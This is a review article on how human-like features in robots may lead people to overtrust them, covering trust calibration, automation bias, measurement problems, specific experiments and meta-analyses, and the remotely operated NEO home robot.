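# Overtrust in robots caused by anthropomorphism, and its consequences for users and professionals

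## What overtrust in a robot is and how it is measured

Overtrust in a robot is trust that exceeds what the robot can do and leads a person to accept a risk the robot cannot remove. The idea comes from the study of automation, where researchers have asked since the 1980s how well operators' trust in their machines matches the machines' performance. Researchers in human-robot interaction took it up only recently, according to *Overtrusting robots*, a research agenda by Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues that grew out of a 2020 workshop. Part of the new interest concerns social robots, which are built to interact with people through speech, gesture or expression. A face or a voice may lead people to believe such a robot has abilities it lacks and to depend on it where they should not.

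That account combines three claims that need separate evidence: that human-like features raise trust, that people overtrust robots, and that the features cause the overtrust. The third could be false even if the first two are true. For example, people might trust a robot more because it has a face but still rely on it no more than they should, and they might overtrust a robot that looks like a plain metal box for other reasons.

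### Trust, reliance and ability

Trust in a robot is a person's willingness to depend on it when they would lose something if it failed. Lee and See's 2004 review *Trust in automation*, which most later work draws on, describes trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the resulting behavior, such as following the robot's advice, leaving a task to it, or no longer checking it.

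Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance, which trust guides but does not fully determine. In a sequence they take from social psychology, beliefs about the machine shape an attitude (trust), the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour (reliance) if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, yet have no time to switch it on. Workload and self-confidence also affect behaviour directly, so a busy operator may rely on a machine despite doubting it.

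What a robot can do depends on the machine, the task and the place. An exoskeleton, a powered frame worn to support or move the limbs, may help a patient walk across a room but be unfit for stairs. Borenstein, Wagner and Howard note in *Overtrust of Pediatric Health-Care Robots* (2018) that the exoskeleton maker Ekso Bionics warns against using its devices for sports or stair climbing.

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the robot can do. Lee and See define overtrust as "poor calibration in which trust exceeds system capabilities". They plot trust against the machine's capability, so that trust equals capability on the diagonal, overtrust lies above it, and distrust lies below it. Overtrust tends to produce misuse, where people rely on a machine inappropriately, and distrust tends to produce disuse, where they reject useful help.

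Two further terms in their account, resolution and specificity, matter for robots. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability, so a person with poor resolution trusts a good machine and a bad one almost equally. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. A patient who trusts the exoskeleton on a level floor but not on stairs has high functional specificity. If the patient instead trusts the device as a whole, specificity is low, and that trust may be about right on average but far too high on the stairs.

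### Accepting too much risk

Borenstein and colleagues add danger to Lee and See's definition because a robot can physically injure its user, whereas overtrust in factory automation typically stops a production line. This contrast is somewhat exaggerated, since Lee and See open their review with pilots who failed to intervene as an autopilot crashed their Airbus. But including danger is useful because it links overtrust to something the person does or permits.

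Their definition covers two situations. In the first, a person accepts a risk because they believe the robot can do something it cannot. For example, parents let a child climb a jungle gym in an exoskeleton because they wrongly expect it to protect the child in a fall. In the second, a person accepts too much risk because they expect the robot to reduce it. For example, a patient overexerts herself because she feels that the device has repaired or replaced a lost ability. An observer could confirm the parents' mistake from a specification sheet. The patient's mistake is harder to establish from outside because the device does help her, though less than she believes.

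Aroyo and colleagues quote another definition, which treats overtrust as a misjudgement of risk. The person underestimates how serious a failure would be, how likely the robot is to fail, or both. Participants in their workshop found it hard to settle on necessary and sufficient conditions for overtrust, but they agreed that its core is a gap between the performance people expect and what the machine can deliver. All of these definitions concern the person's judgement at the time of the decision, so a bad outcome does not prove overtrust. Someone with good reasons to follow a highly reliable robot will occasionally come to harm, and people may overtrust a poor robot for years without being harmed.

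### Two senses of anthropomorphism

Engineers often use "anthropomorphism" to mean the human-like form or behaviour they build into a machine, while psychologists use it to mean something that happens in the observer. Bhatti and Robert (2023), in *What Does It Mean to Anthropomorphize Robots?*, argue that research on robots has blurred the two meanings, and they reserve the word for the second. In this sense, people anthropomorphize a robot when they attribute human traits to it, such as intention or understanding. Human-like design is design that encourages this, and a human-like feature is anything in a robot's looks, voice, movement, manner or description that resembles a person.

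An experimenter can add or remove a robot's face, but can only try to influence which human qualities participants attribute to the robot. Some will see a mind in a robot with no face, while others won't see one even when the face is very good. These attributions also change while the design stays the same. Bhatti and Robert cite studies in which people found it tiring to keep treating a humanoid robot as human-like and came to handle it as a machine. They also distinguish mindful attribution, which a person reasons toward, from mindless attribution, which is a quick response to familiar cues. Someone who responds mindlessly to a robot's voice may well deny that the robot has any human qualities, so a study that relies only on asking participants may miss the response.

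### Automation bias, the rival explanation

People also rely too much on machines with no human-like features. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They mention no human-like feature in the system. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, whether or not the machine looks human. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. In a commission error, they follow a wrong directive without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it.

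Skitka's first experiment shows how strong this tendency can be. Eighty students performed a simulated flight task on a computer. They tracked a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges, and responded when their aircraft symbol passed points on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid, which announced events in one corner of the screen and recommended actions. The experimenters told this group that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always accurate.

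The aid, which was only text on a screen, failed to give a needed prompt in six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six events, against 0.18 among students who had no aid and watched the instruments themselves. On six other occasions the aid gave a directive that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these directives, or about 65%. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six, and only one followed none.

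The same students underestimated the aid's reliability. It was 94% reliable, both in flagging events and in giving correct directives, but they estimated these rates at about 81% and 82%. On Lee and See's graph, those estimates fall on the side of distrust, while the students' behavior looks like overtrust. Estimated reliability is only part of trust, but this mismatch makes it harder to infer people's behavior from their estimates, or the reverse.

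One explanation is that a student who verified every message would have had less attention left for the joystick task, which ran continuously. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, review several accounts of this type, including the proposal that operators knowingly depend on an unreliable aid to save mental effort for other work. They also describe errors that don't involve deference to the machine. A more sensitive warning system usually produces more false alarms. Dealing with these takes time, and under that pressure people search the rest of the scene less thoroughly and miss things, even when the machine's advice was correct. In their own study of computer-aided breast screening, automation bias occurred alongside users' reported mistrust of the tool.

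Excessive reliance is therefore weak evidence of excessive trust, and even weaker evidence that a human-like feature caused it. Aroyo and colleagues define automation bias as thinking a technology more capable than it is, which makes the term almost a synonym for overtrust. In its behavioural sense, however, automation bias is the main alternative to the anthropomorphic explanation, because a person who follows a robot with a face might have followed a loudspeaker just as readily. The two explanations can also overlap. Lee and See cite evidence that people respond socially even to ordinary computers, so users may attribute human qualities to a machine without a face.

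### Questionnaires and behaviour

Most studies measure trust by asking people about it. In the Human-Computer Trust Scale, a current instrument, respondents rate their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale. The statements cover the system's competence, its apparent goodwill toward the user, the risk of using it, and the legal or technical safeguards around it. The trust score is the average of the answers. Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, tried to establish what such a score means. They showed short videos about police facial recognition to 711 people and about biometric payment to 227, administered the scale, and asked respondents to describe their trust by choosing one of seven phrases. They propose that moderate to fairly high trust is desirable, and that "I trust it completely" may be a sign of overtrust.

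This is a sensible prompt for further inquiry, but it doesn't measure overtrust, because the score contains no information about what the system can do. Complete trust is perfectly calibrated if a machine never fails at its task, while even moderate trust in a useless machine is overtrust. The respondents had also only seen descriptions of the systems they were judging. Beltrão and colleagues say that scores need to be interpreted in context, and that it remains uncertain how far a disposition to trust turns into behaviour.

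A simulation also shows why the level of trust and the error in trust need separate measures. In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, Kalluri (2026) simulated teams under several conditions. The highest trust score, 73.2, occurred with an unreliable robot, in a scenario where the team completed only 33.4% of its tasks. Because the agents were simulated, the result doesn't measure how often people behave this way.

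The wording of a question can also make trust in a robot harder to measure. Borenstein and colleagues asked parents how much they would trust their child to handle a risky situation while wearing an exoskeleton. They acknowledge that this measures trust in the child more directly than trust in the exoskeleton.

Questionnaires do predict some behaviour. Alberdi and colleagues report that people's stated trust in a tool is a good guide to how often they use it. Frequency of use, however, is a poor guide to overtrust, as a worked example shows. Suppose that a robot gives a person 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The person's number of correct answers is the number of right recommendations they follow plus the number of wrong ones they reject. Over-reliance is the share of wrong recommendations that they follow.

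| Person | Right ones followed (of 80) | Wrong ones followed (of 20) | Total followed | Correct answers | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 | 4 | 80 | 92 | 20% |
| B | 80 | 18 | 98 | 82 | 90% |
| C | 64 | 16 | 80 | 68 | 80% |

A trust questionnaire might not distinguish Person A from Person B, since both might tick "I mostly trust it", yet A gets 12 more answers right than the robot and B gets two more. Counting how often people follow the robot is not enough either. A and Person C both follow it 80 times in 100, which matches its accuracy, but only A can tell its good advice from its bad advice.

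If B would have given the same wrong answers without the robot, the 18 cases show only that B agreed with it, not that it influenced B. A study can check for this by recording people's answers before they hear the advice, or by including a group that works without the machine, as Skitka did. Overall results can also improve when over-reliance increases. If people followed this robot ten percentage points more often, whether it was right or wrong, they would follow eight more right recommendations and two more wrong ones, and finish with six more correct answers. In Skitka's experiment, too, students with the aid responded correctly to more events in total, 88.67 against 83.68, although they missed more of the events on which it was silent. Whether the overall gain is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Where a single wrong recommendation can injure someone, six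 extra correct answers may not justify the added risk.

### A test for the causal claim

To show that human-likeness causes overtrust, a study must do three things:

1. vary the human-like feature, so that some participants meet a robot with it and others a robot without it;
2. hold the robot's ability constant across the two versions;
3. measure reliance on a robot that is wrong, or that is unable to do what people leave to it.

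Aroyo and colleagues describe an experiment in which people in a staged emergency followed a robot instead of the exit signs, even though the robot had already malfunctioned. The participants relied on a robot that was wrong, but the experiment alone does not show whether any human-like feature led them to do so. Without evidence that one did, automation bias is enough to explain the result.

The second requirement is easy to break by accident. A robot that speaks may also give clearer instructions than one that displays text, and a robot with an arm may point out a direction more precisely than one with a lamp. If people rely more on the robot that communicates better, their trust may be well calibrated. The two versions being compared therefore have to give the same information with the same accuracy, and participants need the same opportunity to learn how good each one is.

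Without the third, a study can show that a feature raises trust but not that the trust is excessive. If participants began by trusting a capable robot too little, a friendly face that raised their trust would have improved their calibration. In the example, the decisive comparison is how many wrong recommendations people accept from each version. If they follow 14 of 20 from the robot with a face and 8 of 20 from an otherwise identical robot without one, the face has raised over-reliance from 40% to 70%, provided the difference is larger than chance would produce. If they follow 14 from both, they are relying too much on the robot, but the face is not the cause.

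## How human-like features lead people to overestimate a robot

People who overestimate a robot because of its face conclude that it is human-like in some respect, such as being able to understand instructions, and infer from this that it can handle the task. Neither conclusion is inevitable. For example, a user can find a robot's voice entirely human and still doubt that it can carry a tray of glasses.

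### Why people reason about robots as if they were human

The most widely cited account of why people anthropomorphize some things and not others is Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo's *On seeing human* (2007). Its first explanation is that people anthropomorphize more when their knowledge of humans comes readily to mind and seems to fit the case. Most people know far more about being a person than about how a robot works, so they use what they know about people to interpret the robot. A later review, *Anthropomorphizing Technology*, separates knowledge of oneself from knowledge of people in general. Someone who sees a robot stop in a doorway may recall why she herself would stop there and assume that the robot is hesitating too.

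Human-like design probably works mainly by bringing to mind what people already know about humans. Eyes or a voice on an object can trigger people's idea of a human, according to Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, an account of Epley's research.

The other two causes are motives. One is the wish to understand and predict one's surroundings, an idea Waytz traces to 1959 work on motivation in the chapter *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*. When a robot swerves for no visible reason, "it wants to get past me" is a convenient explanation. The other motive is the wish for company. *Anthropomorphism of Robots* describes the theory that people who lack social connection look for it around them or invent it, so a lonely person should see more humanity in a robot than someone with plenty of company.

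Since both motives belong to the person, the theory helps explain why people respond differently to the same robot. It covers when people attribute human qualities to a robot, but not whether they then overestimate its ability. For example, a lonely owner may treat a robot as company and still know how often it drops things.

### Agency and experience

It also matters which human quality people attribute to a robot. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) asked visitors to a website to compare 13 characters, including a baby, an adult woman, a frog, a dog, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. In each survey, respondents compared all 78 pairs of characters on a single question, usually about a mental capacity such as feeling pain. In total, 2,040 people completed 2,399 surveys. The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups ratings that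 rise and fall together, to see how many kinds of mind people distinguished.

The study found that the 18 capacities fell into two groups, experience and agency. Experience is the capacity to feel, and it covered 11 of the 18, including hunger, fear, pain and joy. Agency is the capacity to think and act, and it covered self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. Respondents rated God high on agency and low on experience. According to *Robots with Display Screens*, they rated the robot very low on experience but moderate on agency.

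Attributing agency to a robot matters more for overtrust than attributing feelings to it, because a person who credits a robot with planning and memory has a reason to leave it a task. Agency may also be easier to exaggerate. According to *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, people expect machines to compute, plan and carry out tasks, so attributing agency to a machine rarely conflicts with their idea of one, whereas attributing feelings does. A parent would probably notice something odd in thinking that a robot was in pain, but might not in thinking that it remembers which child has an allergy.

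Esposito, Rossi and Rossi write in *Exploring the Influence of Human‑Likeness on Attributing Intentionality to Robot Errors* that people often see a robot's mistakes as deliberate, but that researchers do not yet know whether a human-like appearance strengthens this tendency.

The survey is a limited guide to robots. Only one of its 13 characters was a robot, so the two dimensions describe how a robot differs from babies and frogs but may not capture how robots differ from one another. The survey's 18 capacities also included no physical skills.

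### What people infer from each feature

People draw different conclusions from different parts of a robot. In a review of earlier work, *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, Phillips and de Visser (2026) report that people infer feelings, an understanding of other minds, and a sense of right and wrong from facial features. Beliefs about physical action depend more on arms, legs and hands. *Robots with Display Screens* varied the face on a robot's screen and found that people saw more mind and a better personality in the robot when the face was more human-like. Looks may affect perceived experience more than perceived agency. *Edible agents with perceptible minds* cites one study in which human-like robots scored higher on experience than mechanical ones, and another in which perceived agency depended on the robot's behaviour.

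**Voice and speech.** In the survey by Gray and colleagues, the characters that people believed could communicate were largely those they believed could think, plan and remember. People may make the same connection when a machine answers in full sentences. The style of its speech can also affect how human it seems. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, had 1,256 people consult a chatbot about investing their savings. The chatbot wrote either in a friendly style with small talk or in a distant, procedural one. Its picture was a human photo or a computer, and its name was "David" or "bot#156". On a seven-point scale of how human the chatbot seemed, the friendly style raised the average rating from 3.71 to 4.00. The photo raised it from 3.75 to 3.95, a borderline result.

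When a robot's eyes shift the way human eyes do, people tend to treat the gaze as intentional, but how they interpret the intention is less predictable. Phillips and de Visser imagine a robot with eyes like these backing away when someone approaches. One observer may think it is frightened, while another may think it is politely making room. Both attribute a human capacity to the robot, but only the second assumes it knows how to behave around people.

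Efficient movement can make a robot seem intelligent even if it does not look human. *Beyond embodiment* compared efficient with inefficient behaviour in three robots: NAO, a small humanoid; Duckiebot, a toy-sized car; and Sphero BOLT, a ball. Efficient behaviour raised ratings of intelligence and competence for all three, and the study found strong evidence that the robot's form made no difference to this effect. People are partly right to draw this inference, because efficient movement is real evidence that a robot can find its way. They overestimate the robot when they extend the inference to abilities the movement does not involve.

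A human name alone may do very little to make a machine seem human. In the chatbot experiment, "David" scored 3.86 for human-likeness and "bot#156" scored 3.85. A description can imply more than a name does. In a press release, 1X (2026) calls its home robot NEO "safe, intelligent" and the onboard computer "the robot's brain". A buyer could take either phrase as a statement about what NEO can do.

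### From form to function

In several of these inferences, a person notices a human-like feature, knows what ability it goes with in humans, and assumes the robot has the same ability. A hand suggests that the robot can grip, eyes suggest that it can see, and fluent speech suggests that it can understand. In *FFAB*, Haring, Watanabe and colleagues (2018) call this the form function attribution bias.

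People can nearly always infer one another's abilities from their body parts, because the two develop together, but engineers build a robot's parts and abilities separately. Phillips and de Visser point out that an observer who knows robot design may realise that a robot's "eyes" play no part in its vision and that the designer added them to make people comfortable. Other observers, who have no reason to suspect this, may assume that the robot sees whatever its face is turned toward, even when its camera is elsewhere and points in another direction.

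A working part can also mislead people. NEO's hands have artificial tendons, touch sensors and force control, but Vargas (2026) argues in *Home robots can already walk* that the robot still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores. The hand may be able to hold a wine glass without breaking it, but in a kitchen the robot must also recognise the glass, choose the right force, and notice when the glass starts to slip. People can't tell from looking at the hand whether the robot can do these things.

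The inference is weakest when people take one ability as evidence of another. An adult who can explain how to unload a dishwasher can almost certainly unload one. A language model can give the same explanation without a body, so when engineers connect it to a robot, a good explanation is no evidence that the robot's arm can do the task. People can also underestimate a robot, for example by assuming that one with no visible eyes is blind when it has excellent sensors. Some designers therefore try to match a robot's looks to its abilities.

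### Two experiments on competence and warmth

*Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?* (Christoforakos, Gallucci and colleagues, 2021) reports two online studies of whether such beliefs affect trust. The studies built on research showing that trust between people depends on whether the other person seems competent and whether they seem warm, meaning well-intentioned.

In the first study, 155 people watched a one-minute video of Pepper, a commercial service robot, playing a shell game. A person hid an object under one of three shells and shuffled them, and the robot guessed which shell it was under. The robot was right in either three of the four rounds or only one, which is slightly worse than blind guessing. In half of the videos, the robot had a name, spoke, pointed to the shell and moved its head. In the other half, it had no name, stayed still and showed its answers as text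 on its tablet. Afterwards, participants rated the robot on several scales, including anticipated trust (their faith in its decisions) and trustworthiness.

| What the researchers varied | Perceived competence (1–7) | Anticipated trust (1–7) | Trustworthiness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 3 times in 4, against 1 in 4 | 4.18 against 2.90 | 3.03 against 2.10 | 3.23 against 2.70 |
| Voice, gestures and name, against text only | 3.79 against 3.35 | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |

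The second row shows that people rated the speaking robot as more competent than the silent one, even though it guessed no better. The gap was 0.44 points, about a third of the gap that real performance produced. Since both robots had the same record, people must have overestimated the speaking robot, underestimated the silent one, or both, but the ratings don't show which. The comparison was exploratory, not a planned test, and only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.040), so it needs repeating.

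The human-like cues did not reliably change trust, possibly because their effect was too small to detect. Across participants, each extra point of perceived competence was associated with about 0.28 points more anticipated trust. At that rate, the 0.44-point gain in perceived competence would add about 0.12 points of trust on a seven-point scale, which is usually too small a difference to detect with 155 people. The contrast between the two versions was also mild. Participants saw Pepper's face, arms and hands in every video, so the study tested the effect of a voice, gestures and a name on a robot that already looked human.

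The second study, with 157 people, varied the robot's warmth as it watched another player guess and offered advice. The warm version sympathised when the player lost, gave correct advice and cheered when the player won. The cold version belittled the player, gave misleading advice and cheered when the advice misled the player. Participants trusted the warm robot more, with scores of 3.40 against 2.90 for anticipated trust and 3.37 against 2.22 for trustworthiness. Voice, gestures and name again made no reliable difference to trust. The researchers intended both robots to appear to know the right answer, so that only their intentions differed. But participants who watched the cold robot give bad advice had a practical reason to distrust it as well as a social one.

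Christoforakos and colleagues also looked at how human-like each participant thought the robot was, whichever video they had seen. In the first study, people who saw the robot as more human-like based their judgement of its trustworthiness less on its competence. In the regression estimates, each extra point of perceived competence was associated with about 0.47 more points of trustworthiness among people who gave the robot the lowest score for human-likeness, but only about 0.23 among those who gave it the highest. In the second study, perceived warmth mattered more among people who found the robot more human-like. If both patterns are real, people who see a robot as human-like base their trust more on its manner and less on its ability. But the evidence is weak, because the patterns come from participants' own ratings, not from anything the experimenters varied, and neither p-value is far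 below the usual threshold for significance.

### Perceived human-likeness and trust

The chatbot experiment by Reani and colleagues gave a similar result with eight times as many people, though the chatbot had no body. They measured cognitive trust, which is confidence in the adviser's competence and reliability, and affective trust, which rests on its apparent warmth and goodwill. The chatbot's style, photo and name changed how human-like it seemed, but people did not trust any of the eight designs reliably more than the others. Perceived human-likeness did correlate with trust, at 0.39 for cognitive trust and 0.59 for affective trust.

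Reani and colleagues conclude that design affects trust indirectly, by changing how human-like the system feels to a particular user. This is possible given their figures. Each extra point of perceived human-likeness was associated with 0.22 points more cognitive trust, and the friendly style added only 0.29 points of human-likeness. Multiplying the two gives a gain in trust of about 0.06 points on a seven-point scale. Even an experiment with 1,256 people would miss an effect that small more than half the time.

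Participants rated human-likeness and trust in the same questionnaire after the conversation, so those who liked the advice may also have described the adviser as more human because they already trusted it. Some people also give high ratings to everything. Because the experimenters could randomly assign the adviser's design but not participants' impressions of it, the correlation between the two ratings cannot establish that one causes the other. A stronger test would use a design that changes perceived human-likeness by a point or more and check whether trust also changes.

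The experiment does show that the robot's design had little effect on how human-like it seemed. Differences among the eight designs accounted for 1.6% of the variation in perceived human-likeness. The rest came from differences between participants and from noise in the ratings. This fits the three-factor theory, in which much depends on what a person knows and wants. However, people's general tendency to anthropomorphize was only a weak predictor. Christoforakos and colleagues measured it with a questionnaire, asking participants, for instance, whether they sometimes wonder if their computer runs slowly on purpose after they shout at it. Scores correlated only 0.11 and 0.21 with how human-like the robot seemed in the two studies.

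Each extra point of perceived human-likeness went with about 0.25 points more cognitive trust among people who said they knew little about finance, compared with about 0.17 among those who said they knew a lot. Novices may therefore be more easily influenced by human-likeness, although participants rated their own knowledge and some may have been confident rather than knowledgeable.

Overall, people who found the chatbot more human-like rated its recommendation as slightly more risky, with a correlation of 0.10. However, people with more cognitive trust rated the investment as less risky.

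### A home robot that talks and its remote operator

NEO, a humanoid robot sold by 1X, combines most of these features. It is about 168 centimetres tall, with small dots for eyes and a knitted suit. According to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*, owners can talk to it because it runs a large language model, the type of system behind ChatGPT. They can ask it in ordinary words to fold laundry or water plants, and a fluent answer gives the impression that it can do the task.

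NEO's physical skills are far behind. The Wall Street Journal spent a day testing the robot at 1X's headquarters in October 2025, and SlashGear reports that it did not complete any task on its own. A person in a virtual-reality headset controlled it throughout. *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, an article on the Czech site Smartmania, describes an early press trial in which NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one garment, and almost fell while closing a dishwasher. It was this slow and unsteady even though a human operator was steering it throughout.

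Progress since then is hard to judge from outside the company. In April 2026, 1X announced full-scale production and planned its first customer shipments for the same year. Its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has said that NEO will do most tasks by itself during 2026, though not very well at first. But BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* estimates that the robot probably can't do any task longer than 30 seconds on its own. In late October 2026, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) still described NEO as controlled by an operator in a headset.

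These reports cover NEO's abilities but not its buyers' beliefs about them. Still, owners have an unusual opportunity to misjudge the robot, because its ability depends on who is controlling it. For chores that NEO has not learned, an owner can book a session in which a 1X employee operates it remotely. An owner who watches it prepare the house for dinner guests during such a session has seen what a person can do with NEO's body. If she then leaves it to do a similar job on its own, she is trusting a different and less capable system. In Lee and See's terms, her trust needs high specificity, since it should depend on who is in control. It should also change over time, because 1X uses these sessions to train the robot.

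1X does give owners the information they need for this. The company presents remote operation as a feature of the product, and Smartmania reports that light rings where NEO's ears would be change colour while an employee is connected. Tesla disclosed less when it showed its Optimus humanoids at an event in October 2024. The robots poured drinks and chatted with guests while people remotely controlled part of their work, but Elon Musk did not mention the operators on stage. A guest who relied on his presentation could easily have credited the robots with the operators' skill.

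## Whether human-like features raise trust

People usually say they trust a robot more when it has human-like features, but the effect varies widely. Some experiments find a large increase in trust, others find none, and a few find that people prefer the more mechanical version. Most of these experiments measure trust only by questionnaire, so they are better evidence that human-like features raise trust than that they cause overtrust.

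### The main estimate for robots

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate. *A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction* (Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch, 2021) is the most direct one on this question. It pools 187 effects from 78 studies with about 6,000 participants. Each effect compares people's responses to more and less human-like robots. The effect size, d, is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group.

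The last column of the table converts each value of d into a probability, which is easier to grasp. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who was shown the more human-like robot would give a higher score than a randomly chosen person who was shown the other one, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. If the features made no difference, that chance would be 50%.

| Outcome | d | First person scores higher |
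|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.73 | 70% |
| Perceived intelligence | 0.65 | 68% |
| Task performance | 0.26 | 57% |
| Perceived safety | 0.17 | 55% |

The effect on trust was consistent enough to rule out chance, unlike the effects on task performance and perceived safety, but its size is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.22 to 1.24. At the low end, a person shown the more human-like robot would trust it more than a person shown the less human-like one would trust theirs 56% of the time. At the high end, this would happen 81% of the time.

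Trust rose while perceived safety hardly changed. This is odd, because people who become more willing to depend on a machine that could hurt them would presumably also feel safer around it. Perhaps many trust questionnaires measure a generally good opinion of the robot, or a belief that it is competent, more than willingness to take a risk with it.

The studies' results also varied far more than chance would produce (high heterogeneity), so their average is a poor predictor of the effect for any particular robot. Roesler and colleagues therefore looked for moderators, the circumstances that make an effect larger or smaller, and found that human-like design helped consistently with social robots but not in other fields. This may be because a social robot's job is to interact with people, which a face or a gesture helps it do, whereas a face on a factory arm may contribute nothing to the work.

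The effect on trust also depended on the kind of feature. Describing a robot in human terms without changing the robot itself had almost no effect. This is consistent with the results for Reani and colleagues' chatbot, which people found no more human when it was called "David" than when it was called "bot#156". A name or a story may still affect trust when combined with a voice or a face, but there is little evidence that either does so alone.

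Roesler and colleagues left out studies of the uncanny valley, the unease that nearly human machines can cause. Their estimate therefore applies to robots that range from mechanical to moderately human-like, not to lifelike androids. Including those studies might well have lowered the estimate.

### Smaller effects in other meta-analyses

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot* (Xu, Chen and You, 2023), a second meta-analysis, found a much weaker effect. It combined 44 effects of social cues, such as a voice, a gesture or a smile, on trust, with 4,147 participants in all. The researchers compared more natural or human-like versions of these cues with more artificial ones. The average correlation with trust was between 0.14 and 0.17, which corresponds to a d of roughly 0.28 to 0.35. That is less than half of the 0.73 that Roesler and colleagues found, though still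 inside their confidence interval. If one person were picked at random from each group, the person who saw the more human-like version would trust it more 58% to 60% of the time.

The correlation is given as a range because nine of the 44 results came from studies that reported only that the effect was not significant. Xu and colleagues first counted these as zero, which probably makes the average too low, and then left them out, which probably makes it too high. They did the same for each kind of cue. The table leaves out two other effects, which involved cues such as touch.

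| Kind of cue | Number of effects | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 13 | 0.10 to 0.12 |
| Voice | 8 | 0.13 |
| Facial cues, such as gaze and smiles | 6 | 0.17 to 0.28 |
| Movement | 8 | 0.20 to 0.31 |
| Language | 7 | 0.22 |

Appearance had the weakest effect, and its confidence interval included zero with each method the researchers used. This fits poorly with the popular view that a human-like body is the main cause of overtrust. How a robot uses its face, limbs and words seems to matter more than its shape. Xu and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that some people regard an obviously mechanical system as more objective and that human-like machines have lost their novelty, but their data can't show which is right.

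The categories are also rougher than they look in the table. One of the seven language effects comes from comparing a robot that made no errors with one that did, which is a difference in performance rather than language. Leaving it out would lower the language average only slightly, to about 0.20. The voice studies range from a comparison of two human-sounding voices, which found almost no difference, to a comparison of a smiling voice with a neutral one, which found a fairly large difference. The largest voice study, with 640 people, compared a human voice with a synthetic one and found a correlation of only about 0.07.

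Differences in method may explain why this estimate is lower than Roesler and colleagues'. Xu and colleagues included chatbots and on-screen characters, and found larger effects when a physical robot was in the same place as the participants. They also found smaller effects among university students, so laboratory studies that recruit on campus may understate how strongly other people respond. Their dataset contains no industrial robots, so it provides no evidence about factories.

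They also report that the effect was larger in studies with more women, and conclude that social cues raise women's trust more than men's. The evidence for this is weak, because studies with more women may also have used different robots or tasks. Only comparing women and men within the same study could separate these explanations.

Xu and colleagues excluded five articles that measured behaviour, such as how people divided up resources, instead of asking about trust. This matters for overtrust because their result therefore reflects only the trust people report.

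*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) compared the effects of a robot's attributes and its performance on trust. Attributes included human-likeness, personality and how close the robot stands, while performance included reliability and false alarms. In experiments, the average effect on trust was d = 0.47 for attributes and 0.71 for performance. The performance figure is based on only two studies, so the ranking is less certain than it looks. In correlational studies, the correlation with trust was 0.03 for attributes and 0.34 for performance.

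Hancock and colleagues also repeat a story about an American bomb-disposal unit that named its robot Sgt. Talon, promoted it, and awarded it Purple Hearts for its work. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that trust can also lead people to see a robot as human-like. These soldiers seem to have treated the robot as a comrade because it had proved reliable. If that is common, a correlation between seeing a robot as human-like and trusting it may partly reflect how well the robot has performed.

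### A self-driving car called Iris

In the best-known single experiment, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014), in *The Mind in the Machine*, randomly assigned 100 people in a driving simulator to one of three vehicles. The first was an ordinary car that they drove themselves. The second could control its own steering and speed. The third had the same abilities but also had a name (Iris), a gender (female) and a recorded human voice.

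The researchers gave participants in both self-driving cars much the same information. In the plain car, an experimenter followed a script that described the car's features, suggested when to use them, and announced what was about to happen. In the other, Iris's voice delivered the same script with small changes. Better instructions therefore could not explain any extra trust in Iris. But because the name, gender and voice always appeared together, the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

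Participants drove two courses of about six minutes each. After the first, they answered questions about how smart the car was, how well it could sense and anticipate events, and how much they trusted it. Near the end of the second course, another vehicle pulled out and hit them. The researchers designed the crash to be unavoidable, and only one person, in the ordinary car, avoided it. The researchers recorded participants' heart rates, and observers later watched videos of the drivers and rated how startled they looked.

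Iris seemed to have more of a mind than the plain self-driving car (d = 0.65). On a combined measure of trust, Iris also came out ahead, with d = 0.48. The parts of that measure tell different stories, though:

- **Questionnaire answers.** People said they trusted Iris more than the plain self-driving car, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.14).
- **Reactions to the crash.** People in Iris were calmer, judged by heart rate and startle together (d = 0.68).

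Waytz and colleagues write in their discussion that drivers reported trusting Iris more, but their test does not establish this. The evidence for higher trust is mostly that drivers stayed calmer during the crash, and calmness is an indirect sign of trust. A familiar voice might calm a driver regardless of what they think of the car's ability. The two measures of calm were also only weakly correlated (0.28). People who drove the ordinary car themselves were about as calm as those in the plain self-driving car, although they had no automated driver to trust.

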